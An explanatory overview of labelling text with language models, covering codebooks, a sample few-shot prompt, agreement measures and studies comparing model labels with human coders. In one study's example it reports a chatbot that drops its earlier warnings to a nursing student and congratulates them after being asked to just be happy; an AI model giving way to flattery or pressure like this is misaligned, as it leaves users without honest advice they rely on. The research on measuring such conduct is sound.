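# Labelling text with language models instead of people: few-shot prompting, agreement with human coders, and circular evaluation

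## How a language model labels text, and how agreement is measured

Text annotation, or labelling, means reading pieces of text and assigning each one to a category. Social scientists, who call it content analysis, have long done it by hand, sorting news articles by topic, speeches by tone, and survey answers by the reason people give. In the last few years, many of them have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the labelling. The companies that run those chatbots use the same method to learn what people talk about with them. Much of the appeal is speed and price. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label slightly more than 75,000 texts for under 500 dollars, at about a thousand texts an hour.

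Researchers usually go on to count the labels, compare the counts between groups or use the labels in a regression. Errors in the labels carry over into the results of this downstream analysis. A finding such as "a tenth of these conversations involve emotional support" therefore depends on the labeller, the model that assigned the labels. When a chatbot wrote the texts, another concern is that the labeller may be the model under study or a closely related one.

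### From codebook to labelled corpus

Content analysis starts from a concept, such as hostility in online comments. The researcher writes a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for hard cases, such as whether sarcasm counts as hostile, or an insult to a politician who will never read it. Two or more people, called coders, apply the codebook to the same texts, and the researcher computes how far they agree. If agreement is poor, the codebook needs more work. Once agreement is good enough, the coders label the remaining texts.

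Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set out the conditions for a meaningful agreement score. The coders must work independently from the same instructions, on a random sample of the texts or something close to one, and another team must be able to find similar coders. Independence is the easiest condition to break. If two coders settle difficult cases together, they will agree with each other, but someone who has only the codebook may label those cases differently.

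A language model can serve as one more coder in this routine. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) recommends drafting the instructions, having people and the model label the same small sample, going through the disagreements, revising, and repeating until the output is good enough.

Most of the labour goes into the definitions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. They built every prompt from seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, a definition of the category, classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. The three also labelled the texts themselves, and their agreement on one task depended heavily on the rules. When they first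 labelled mentions of an adversary's domestic politics, their chance-corrected agreement (explained below) was only about 0.27. After they rewrote the codebook with tighter definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases, agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64.

Chatbot conversations often have no ready-made codebook, so researchers have to derive the categories from the transcripts. For *Conduct Under Pressure*, a study of what chatbots do when a user insists, pleads or flatters, Parikh (2026) read 40 transcripts, noted 97 distinct things the chatbots did, and merged these into a draft set of categories. Six language models then applied the draft to every transcript. Parikh compared their labels with the author's own, revised the definitions once where the labels disagreed, and froze the codebook before computing any results. The final version has one label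 for whether the chatbot held its position or gave way, and 17 for how it did so. Parikh froze the codebook because people who grade outputs tend to shift their criteria as they go, and if the definitions keep changing, it becomes unclear which version produced which result.

The unit is the stretch of text that receives a label. It can be a single message, an exchange (one user message and the reply) or a whole conversation, and the choice changes the reported rate. If 5% of a chatbot's replies validate a user's feeling, and the replies are independent, then about 64% of twenty-reply conversations contain at least one such reply, and a headline could correctly use either figure.

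The unit also determines what evidence the labeller has. In one of Parikh's scenes, a nursing student announces a plan to drop out in the final semester and run an Etsy shop. The first two replies from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol contain clear warnings. The user then asks it to just be happy for them, and the third reply consists of congratulations and an apology for having dwelt on the risks. A labeller given only the third reply would see a warm message and have no reason to read more into it. Parikh labels whole transcripts and counts taking back a warning as giving way, so this conversation gets that label.

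When the unit is smaller than the conversation, the researcher must decide how many earlier messages to show with it. More context gives the labeller more information, but it also raises the cost, since every call includes the full prompt. Törnberg warns that performance can fall as prompts get longer. The model may also label something in the context instead of the target message. The human coders need to see the same material and rules as the model. Otherwise, a disagreement may reflect only a difference in what they were shown.

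A zero-shot prompt contains the codebook but no labelled examples, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of them. Törnberg suggests starting without examples and adding them if the results are disappointing, though whether they help depends on the task and the model. Texts the model got wrong in the pilot are an obvious source of examples, and Pangakis and Wolken used them when refining their prompts.

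The prompt lists the permitted labels and fixes a format for the answer, usually JSON (a plain-text format of named fields), so that a program can read it. Törnberg recommends including an "uncertain" option, which reduces arbitrary answers on texts that do not settle the question. Parikh required a verbatim quotation from the transcript for every label. A text search can then confirm that the quoted words exist. Researchers usually set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, at or near zero. They also usually record the exact model version, because providers change and withdraw models.

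A script then reads each answer and stores the label. It can't parse some answers because the format is broken, the label is not on the list, or the model has refused. Törnberg points out that refusals are a particular problem with controversial material, because developers train models to avoid it. Researchers have to decide in advance how the script will handle answers it can't parse, because recording them as "no" makes the category look rarer than it is.

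Before the full run, people label a validation sample, and the researcher scores the model against their labels, called the reference labels. The sample must not include texts used to tune the prompt, because that would inflate the score. Pangakis and Wolken used 250 human-labelled texts to improve each prompt and a separate 1,000 to test it. Törnberg's practical minimum is 20 to 30 examples of each category. If a category makes up 5% of the texts, a random sample needs about 400 to 600 texts to contain that many. If the texts come in several languages or from several kinds of user, the researcher needs to check each group separately. Once the scores are acceptable, the model labels the whole corpus, and statistical methods can then use the human labels to correct estimates based on the model's labels.

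### A few-shot prompt written out

Here is an invented example of a prompt for labelling whether a chatbot's reply validates the user's feeling. A working prompt would include the user's actual message, but this one uses a one-line description instead.

```
You label replies written by a chatbot.

Question: does the reply validate the user's feeling?

"yes": the reply refers to an emotion the user expressed
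  and treats that emotion as understandable.
"no": the reply only gives advice, only agrees with the
  user's opinion, or offers sympathy without referring
  to an emotion.
"uncertain": the text does not settle the question.

Label the reply, not the user's situation.
Return JSON with the fields "label" and "quote". Copy the
quote word for word from the reply. Leave it empty unless
the label is "yes".

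Example 1. The user is hurt because a friend has cancelled
for the third time. The reply is "Of course that hurts.
Anyone would feel let down by now."
Correct output: {"label": "yes", "quote": "Of course that hurts."}

Example 2. The user has an interview tomorrow and is too
nervous to sleep. The reply is "Nerves make sense when you
want the job this much. Try writing down the questions you
expect."
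Correct output: {"label": "yes", "quote": "Nerves make sense
when you want the job this much."}

Example 3. The user is furious that a landlord has kept the
deposit. The reply is "You're right, there were no grounds
for keeping it. Send a written complaint this week."
Correct output: {"label": "no", "quote": ""}

Now label this reply. The user has failed a driving test
and feels stupid. The reply is "Plenty of people fail the
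first time, and it's normal to feel foolish afterwards.
You can rebook in ten days."
```

A model that applies these rules as intended returns one line:

```
{"label": "yes", "quote": "it's normal to feel foolish afterwards"}
```

The second example mixes validation with advice, so that the model doesn't answer "no" just because a reply contains advice. The third is a near miss, in which the reply takes the user's side about the deposit but doesn't address the anger. An unrelated reply, such as a soup recipe, would also be a correct negative example, but it wouldn't show the model where the boundary is. Without the three examples, the prompt would be zero-shot.

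A language model generates text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far, and the label is the continuation it produces after the prompt. No part of the model is dedicated to the category being labelled. Törnberg suggests sending each example as a pair of messages, an invented request and an invented answer, so that the real item arrives as the next request.

### Why social categories are harder than topics

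A careful reader could disagree with the label above, because "Plenty of people fail the first time" might comfort one person and seem dismissive to another. Readers disagree less about topics, because the words that mark a topic are usually in the text. In the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 on whether a text concerned taxes and −0.02, no better than guessing, on whether it used emotive rhetoric. They deliberately skipped the training and discussion that coding teams normally get, so both figures probably understate what a practised team would reach.

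Labels for social categories depend on things outside the text. One is context, as the nursing student's conversation shows. Another is the writer's intent, which the coder has to guess, since "well done" can be meant as praise or mockery. Labels also depend on the reader. Nakamura and colleagues adopt the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's view that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities, so two attentive people can read the same passage differently without either being mistaken. In Parikh's study, three people, two of them trained for 45 minutes on a worked example, labelled the manner of 50 conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46. Pangakis and Wolken found that the model's labels also differed more from the human ones on tasks that required cultural knowledge, such as the difference between national, racial and religious identity, or inferences about conversational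 context.

Researchers could avoid disagreement between coders by using a mechanical rule, such as counting replies that contain "I understand how you feel". Every coder would get the same total, but the count would miss most validation and include some that is empty. How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. Parikh found that a simple search for empathetic phrases ranked chatbots in much the same order as the full labels did, with a correlation of 0.71. That may be good enough for comparing the overall habits of 60 models, but it provides little evidence about whether any single reply was labelled correctly.

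### The measures

Suppose that two coders answer yes or no for each of $N$ messages. Let $a$ be the number that both mark yes, $d$ the number that both mark no, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only the first or only the second marks yes. Raw agreement is the share of messages on which they match:

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{N}$$

The statistician Jacob Cohen regarded this as "the most primitive approach", in words that *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) quotes from his 1960 article, because coders will match some of the time by accident. His remedy, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the accidental part:

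$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder kept their own totals of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. If the first coder says yes at rate $r_1$ and the second at rate $r_2$, then $p_e = r_1 r_2 + (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

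$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed within texts, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if all the labels, pooled over the coders, had landed on texts at random. For two coders and a yes/no category, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to

$$\alpha = 1 - (n - 1)\,\frac{b + c}{n_0\, n_1}$$

where $n$ is the total number of labels (two per message), $n_1$ the number of yeses and $n_0$ the number of noes. The general form takes any number of coders and copes with gaps where a coder skipped a text. It can also treat a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a distant one.

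Kappa and alpha treat the coders as equals. Precision and recall do not: they take one set of labels as the reference and score the other against it. Counting a true positive (TP) where both say yes, a false positive (FP) where only the labeller does, and a false negative (FN) where only the reference does,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

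Precision is the share of the labeller's yes labels that are right, and recall is the share of the reference yes labels that the labeller found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. "Accuracy" here means raw agreement with the reference labels.

### Two cases of 100 messages

In the first case, each coder marks 20 of 100 messages as validating a feeling, and they have 12 of those messages in common. In the second case, the category is rarer, so each coder marks 5 messages, and they have 2 in common.

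| | 20 marked by each | 5 marked by each |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 12 | 2 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 8 | 3 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 8 | 3 |
| Both say no | 72 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Precision, recall and F1 (first coder as reference) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

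In the first case, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.50. In the second case, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37.

The rarer category has higher raw agreement because 92 of its 94 matches are messages that both coders marked no. Two coders who each ticked five messages at random would match on 90.5 on average. That leaves 9.5 points of possible agreement above chance, of which these coders achieved 3.5. In the first case, the coders achieved a larger share, 16 of a possible 32 points. F1, which ignores the joint noes, is also lower for the rarer category, even without a correction for chance.

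Accuracy can be high even when a labeller finds none of the positive cases. If the first coder's labels, which include five yeses, are the reference, a program that answers "no" to everything has an accuracy of 95%, better than the second coder's 94%, but its kappa and recall are both zero. Törnberg warns against accuracy for this reason. The pattern was milder in the 27 tasks that Pangakis and Wolken gave to GPT-4, where the median accuracy was 0.85 and the median F1 was 0.71.

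Chance-corrected measures are unstable when a category is rare. In the rare-category example, if the second coder changes one answer from no to yes on a message the first coder had marked, kappa rises from 0.37 to 0.52. Nakamura and colleagues had a similar task, judging whether texts raised commercial issues, with raw agreement of 90% and an alpha of 0.37. They caution that with 100 texts a single label can shift alpha a great deal. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal issues from court decisions, reports an extreme case. Ratings of the form of the summaries had a kappa of −0.11, although they matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. One rating was so common that the agreement expected by chance was slightly higher than the actual agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026)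 reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together, which seems sensible whenever one label is scarce.

Kappa and alpha are usually close, as in the table, but specialists dispute which is better. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa bases its estimate of chance agreement on each coder's own habits, and so gives higher scores when those habits differ. In the first case, if the coders still agree on 84% of messages and share 12 yeses, but all 16 disagreements run one way, the first coder marks 28 messages and the second only 12. Kappa rises to 0.52 while alpha stays at 0.50. The rise is small but in the wrong direction, because the coders now differ by a factor of more than two on how common the category is. Whichever score is used, the direction of the disagreements has to be checked separately.

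No agreement score has a natural passing mark. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders used a four-step scale to rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The data would probably fail a project's requirement of 0.80 but almost certainly meet one of 0.70. Hayes and Krippendorff consider better-than-chance agreement far too low a standard, because the remaining errors must be tolerable for the later analysis.

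### How far raw agreement overstates

Chatbot evaluations often use a language model as a judge, a labeller that reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 such judges on three public test sets and compared each judge's raw agreement with its kappa. On MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons made by human experts, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa, with an average gap of 38.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with the experts 85% of the time. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench, where the judge has to pick the answer that people preferred.

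Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If its three labels, "first", "second" and "tie", were equally common, as Norman and colleagues assume, chance agreement would be one third, and a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from the ties. Norman and colleagues compute raw agreement only on pairs where the expert chose a winner, but their kappa appears to include tied pairs, and the judges would have to do badly on those to produce so large a gap. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, so they can't explain the large gap, as Norman and colleagues say they do. The lopsided case above had the high chance agreement, 90.5%. On RewardBench, which has two evenly split labels, the formula comes close to the published values. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% implies a kappa of 0.91, and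 the reported kappa is 0.90. Still, a judge reported to have "85% agreement" may have a kappa near 0.5 on the full set of labels.

### Reliability and validity

All these scores concern reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity, a separate property, is whether the result reflects the concept the researcher had in mind. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links each property to a kind of error. Random error scatters repeated measurements, which reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them all in the same direction, which reduces validity.

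A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still make systematic errors. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent across repeated runs. Norman and colleagues ran their judges several times over the same pairs and also swapped the order of the two answers. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, agreeing with itself at 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench, 0.29.

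The same thing can happen with emotional validation. A labeller that marks every polite reply as validating will be consistent from run to run, and a second model that does the same will agree with it. Human coders might agree as well, if the codebook is loose enough to count politeness as validation. Comparing a labeller with human labels tests what measurement theorists call convergent validity, which is whether a new measure moves with an established one. Chehbouni and colleagues list it as one of seven kinds of evidence for validity. Others concern whether the codebook covers every relevant aspect of the concept, whether the scores reflect a neighbouring concept such as politeness, and whether they predict anything that the concept ought to predict.

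Convergent validity also assumes that the human labels are sound. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three papers used SummEval, a standard set of human ratings of text summaries, to test model judges on "fluency". The original raters had scored how well written and grammatical the individual sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the later papers used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave its judge no definition. A correlation with the human ratings is hard to interpret when the model and the raters were assessing different things.

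Models' labels can also influence the human reference labels. After the three people in Parikh's study had finished labelling, Parikh reviewed each case where their labels differed from the models' and decided the label. Agreement among the human sets rose from 0.46 to 0.79. Parikh acknowledges that this mostly measures one person's consistency, and that the comparison with the models had become partly circular, because 112 of the 113 labels Parikh added were ones that at least three of the six models had already produced. Labels that people make before seeing any model output are a cleaner test, even though they show lower agreement.

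When a model and a human coder disagree, the agreement score alone does not show which is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the codebook allow both answers. Telling these apart requires several people to label the same texts, so that the model's disagreement with a person can be compared with people's disagreement with each other.

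## Comparisons with human coders on the same texts

The first large comparisons between language models and human coders took one set of human labels as correct and counted how often the model matched them. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate posts. They gave the same codebook to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The labels covered each text's relevance, topic, position on a US internet law and framing of the issue. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels. On average, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

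Those accuracy figures count only texts on which two students agreed, which excludes the hardest texts. The students' labels also defined the right answer, so ChatGPT could not have scored higher than they did. Gilardi and colleagues report that ChatGPT had higher "intercoder agreement" than the students, but this compares agreement between two runs of a single model with agreement between two people. Two students gave the same label 79% of the time, and two runs of ChatGPT did so 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one.

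Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, compared GPT-4 with human coders at guessing a politician's party from one Twitter post, a task where the correct answer is on record. The American part had 500 posts, half from each party, from the two months before an election. GPT-4 was right on 93.4% of them. Three researchers with doctorates averaged 83.0%, and their majority vote reached 86.0%. Crowd workers averaged 80.4%, and the most common answer among the ten who read each post was right 85.4% of the time.

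This result doesn't depend on human labels, and it shows that a model can outperform experts at reading some texts. It is weaker evidence about labelling with a codebook, because the task was to guess a fact about the author, which depends more on knowledge of American politics than on a definition. The posts had also been public for some time before GPT-4 appeared, so its training data may have included some of them. Törnberg added a check on randomly chosen users whose affiliation was not publicly known.

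In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) covered far more tasks. They ran 13 models, without examples in the prompt, on existing datasets for emotion, stance, politeness, empathy and much else, using at most 500 texts per task, and scored them against each dataset's own labels. On 8 of 17 tasks, the best model's kappa was between 0.40 and 0.65. On five others it was 0.15 or lower, including toxicity in conversations (0.11) and empathy on mental health platforms (0.04). Each figure is for the best model on that task, so a researcher who had to choose one model in advance would probably have got worse results. The models tended to do well when a category had its everyday meaning, as "anger" does, and badly when experts had devised the categories.

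A model may also have memorised public datasets. To avoid this, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, took their 27 tasks from datasets kept in password-protected archives or obtained from the researchers who owned them. They compared GPT-4's labels with the human labels from the original studies. F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97 across tasks, and precision or recall was below 0.5 on nine of the 27. Two tasks from the same dataset had scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so a good result for one category is weak evidence about another, even in the same dataset.

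### Thirteen models and three people

All of these comparisons except Törnberg's assume that the human labels are correct. Nakamura and colleagues dropped that assumption and examined whether models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. If both are true, they call the models and people "observationally equivalent".

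They took 13 articles from leading political science journals and added a 14th as a hard case. The 14th asked whether speakers at the United Nations present climate change as a security issue, a concept that is probably rare in the models' training data. They drew 100 random texts from each study and chose one concept per study to label. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled every text using the same codebook as the three authors, who are doctoral students trained in political science. The three did not discuss difficult cases with each other, because doing so would have given them information that the models lacked.

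On the seven tasks where the three people agreed better, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the people fell to 0.28. Those models' scores also fell, to between 0.29 and 0.44, but they still agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues call the models' agreement "comparable" to that among people. That is a fair description of the best models, but the lowest of these scores on the first seven tasks, 0.47, is well below the people's 0.61.

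Nakamura and colleagues then looked at individual texts, setting aside the labels of one of the three human coders at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not, and compared each model's label with the one they had set aside. They also measured disagreement among the 13 models on a scale from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

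| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the people (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match the person set aside, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the person set aside, ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, people unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
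| Disagreement among models, people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The 66% is how often the models matched the majority on contested texts, where random guessing would match it 50% of the time. This is because each person could only answer yes or no, so when the other two disagreed, the person set aside must have agreed with one of them and formed a majority.

On clear texts, by contrast, the person set aside sometimes disagrees with the other two, and a model that gives the same label as those two is marked wrong. After adjustment for this, the published averages imply that the models gave a different label from all three people on between 5% and 10% of the texts where the three agreed. That share is small, but in four of the 14 studies fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and reversing a few labels in every hundred could change the number of positives considerably.

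If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. This was tested by rewriting the codebook for records of what advisers told American presidents during Cold War crises, which raised alpha among the three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the human coders under the new rules, several of them scoring between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model did worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

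This is the study's best evidence that poor rules caused much of the disagreement, since the texts and the people stayed the same, but it comes from a single task. The three people had already labelled the texts once and had written the new rules themselves, so some of their improvement may be due to familiarity. The models' gains don't rule that out, because more consistent human labels are easier for any labeller to match.

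The 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which the models had agreed least. The workers also disagreed more with each other on texts where the models or the three people had disagreed. The models consistently agreed with the three people more than the workers did. This supports Gilardi and colleagues' result without treating any human label as the truth.

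### Ambiguous texts and hard texts

Nakamura and colleagues' results support their conclusion that researchers should not automatically count a disagreement between the model and a person as the model's error. They also infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the rules. This is harder to establish because people also disagree about hard questions that have definite answers. For example, people who add up long columns of figures will disagree more often than people who add up short ones, even though each column has only one total.

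One of Törnberg's posts would count as contested by Nakamura and colleagues' test, although it had a correct answer. The post praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month for showing how people with the condition contribute to their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it, but the author was a Republican. GPT-4 identified the party correctly, and when Törnberg prompted it for an explanation, it connected the post with opposition to abortion.

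Most of the people made the same mistake, probably because they associate concern for disadvantaged groups with Democrats. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up such associations too. If GPT-4 had shared this association, its mistake would have raised its agreement score. A study that compares models only with people can't detect a bias that both have. Nakamura and colleagues describe their comparisons as indirect evidence of quality, because they do not observe the truth.

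Another objection is that agreement of 0.28 is a low standard to match. Suppose, contrary to Nakamura and colleagues' view, that every text has a correct label, and that people make independent mistakes without leaning towards yes or no overall. A labeller that never erred would then agree with each person better than two people agree with each other, because only one member of the pair would be making mistakes. Its chance-corrected agreement with a person would be the square root of the agreement between two people:

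$$\kappa_{\text{perfect, person}} = \sqrt{\kappa_{\text{person, person}}}$$

That gives about 0.78 for the more reliable tasks and about 0.53 for the less reliable ones. All the models scored below these levels. On the same assumptions, a model that equals the human figure is about as accurate as one of the three people working alone without training. The models that reached 0.44 on the less reliable tasks would be more accurate than that person but less accurate than a perfect labeller.

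The three coders were also the authors. They had skipped the usual training and had prepared the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models they tested. In an appendix, they report several checks on their labels. Three of the studies had original human labels for the same category, and the authors disagreed with those labels no more than with each other.

They also recruited five outside experts with doctorates in political science who worked on the subjects of two of the studies. Each expert labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the models had largely agreed and 10 on which they had split.

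| Agreement within each group | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models split |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 93% | 60% |
| The three authors | 93% | 60% |
| The 13 models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The way the authors chose the texts determines the models' row but not the experts' row. The experts also disagreed on the texts that the models had disagreed on, so lack of expertise does not explain the authors' disagreements. The sample of experts is small, with two for one study and three for the other.

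A further check used codebooks and labels from other research teams. One task was to decide whether a sentence contains nostalgic rhetoric. The four original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with each other, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 against them and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.57. On a task with three categories, the six original coders had an alpha of only 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both reached about 0.44. Low agreement therefore also occurs among coders other than the three untrained students. These checks address much of the concern about who the coders were, but they don't address the problem of shared bias, because every comparison is still with people.

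### Definitions and the names of labels

A model can also mislabel a clear text by not applying the researcher's definition. Researchers often define familiar words in their own way. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, leaves such rallies out of its protest category. A model that relies on the general meaning of "protest" will give a supportive rally the same label under both definitions, so one of those labels must be wrong.

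*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) tested whether models follow such definitions. It compared the output of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with human labels from three existing codebooks, which cover American protests (8 categories), political violence in Pakistan (12) and party manifestos (142). Neither model received further training. The better model's F1 was 0.65 on protests, 0.57 on political violence and 0.21 on manifestos.

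To find out why, they changed the category names in the Pakistan codebook. In one version, they swapped the names, so that "riot", for example, was paired with another category's definition. In another, they replaced the names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1". A coder who follows the definitions would do as well as before, but both models did worse.

Another test added a rule that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the text. The model had to answer correctly with both additions, with neither, and with each one alone. Both models did poorly. Similar mistakes occurred in ordinary labelling. For example, the manifesto codebook excludes education from its category for support of the welfare state, but Mistral 7B suggested that category for a sentence in favour of education funding.

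Ziems and colleagues had seen something similar in a dataset of implicit hate speech, whose "stereotype" category requires a text to associate a group with particular characteristics. The models applied the label to many texts that did not do so. Of these false positives, 86% contained a term for a social group, and the term alone seems to have been enough for the models to apply the label.

Ambiguity can't account for most of these failures. Halterman and Keith then trained Mistral 7B on about 21,000 labelled texts from the Pakistan dataset, and its F1 on other texts from the dataset rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Training could not have helped so much if those texts had been too ambiguous to classify. Some of the gain may come from learning the original coders' habits, but the improvement still shows that the labels followed patterns the model had missed before this training.

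Nakamura and colleagues reply that newer models do better. They gave their 13 models 100 texts from the same Pakistan dataset, along with Halterman and Keith's version of the codebook. Alpha with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. The three authors averaged only 0.46 with the same codebook. This is strong evidence that the results for small models from 2024 are out of date as a measure of how well a model can reproduce the labels.

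Agreement with the human coders is weaker evidence that the newer models follow the definitions. The texts are short summaries written by the original project's annotators, and the wording may reveal which category the annotators had in mind. A model can also score well by relying on the category names, as long as they mostly match the definitions. Renaming the categories or swapping their names would show whether a model is using the names or the definitions, and a researcher can run that test on any new model and codebook in an afternoon.

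### Rituals on which people agreed

In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) found that models often do poorly even where people agree, which suggests that ambiguity is not the main cause of disagreement. Seven models labelled 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures, written by anthropologists, half of them longer than about 650 words. The models labelled 115 features of each ritual, such as its purpose, the movements involved and the discomfort of the participants. The best model's average F1 across the features was 0.41. Models did fairly well on features stated outright, such as dancing or a funeral, but poorly on those that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

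For most of those features, a single expert supplied the reference labels, so the result alone does not show whether other people would have agreed. For six further features, all about people moving or making sounds in unison, two coders worked independently, with an average kappa of 0.57, and then settled their differences. The models generally did better on features with higher human agreement, as Nakamura and colleagues would expect. But on singing in unison, where the coders had a kappa of 0.92, the best model's F1 was 0.75 and the models' average was 0.57.

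Goodall and colleagues compare the people's kappa with the models' F1, which makes the models look slightly better than they were. On the same yes/no labels, F1 is never lower than kappa when the coders agree better than chance, and it was higher in the two worked cases of 100 messages above. For dancing in unison, both figures were 0.79, which they count as a tie. The people's F1 would have been at least 0.79 and probably somewhat higher.

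People and models also tended to make different kinds of errors. People rarely reported a feature that was absent (4% of the time) but missed about half of those that were present. Most models were more likely to report absent features, and they did so more often in longer texts. Pangakis and colleagues had found a similar tendency in GPT-4, whose recall was higher than its precision on 20 of their 27 tasks. Ambiguity can lead people and models to disagree, but it doesn't explain why models so often err towards reporting a feature.

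Goodall and colleagues' models agreed with each other less than people did, with an average kappa of 0.23. Nakamura and colleagues found much closer agreement among their models on most texts. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Goodall and colleagues included Llama 3.2 3B, which marked nearly every feature as present, and Perplexity Sonar, a web-search model that received the ritual's name and the source's title but not the excerpt.

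The prompts also gave only a short definition of each feature, without the inclusion rules and examples of a full codebook, and Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a better codebook might have narrowed the gap. But the definition of singing was clear enough for two people to agree almost perfectly, so the shortfall there looks like model error, at least for the models of 2025. The effect of length is also a reason for caution about long chatbot conversations, which none of these studies used.

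### A benchmark with labels from models

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports much higher scores. It introduces ContentBench, a public test whose first dataset has 1,000 short posts about academic research. Models must label each post as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a remark on procedure. Of 59 inexpensive models, the best ten agreed with the reference labels on 97% to almost 100% of the posts. Several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

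GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 each labelled them. A post entered the dataset only if all three models gave it the same label. Haman then checked all 1,000 labelled posts for obvious mistakes. No human coders labelled the posts independently, so the scores measure how well cheap models reproduce the judgement of expensive ones. Haman makes much the same point, and says that the results are not definitive evidence of parity with trained coding teams.

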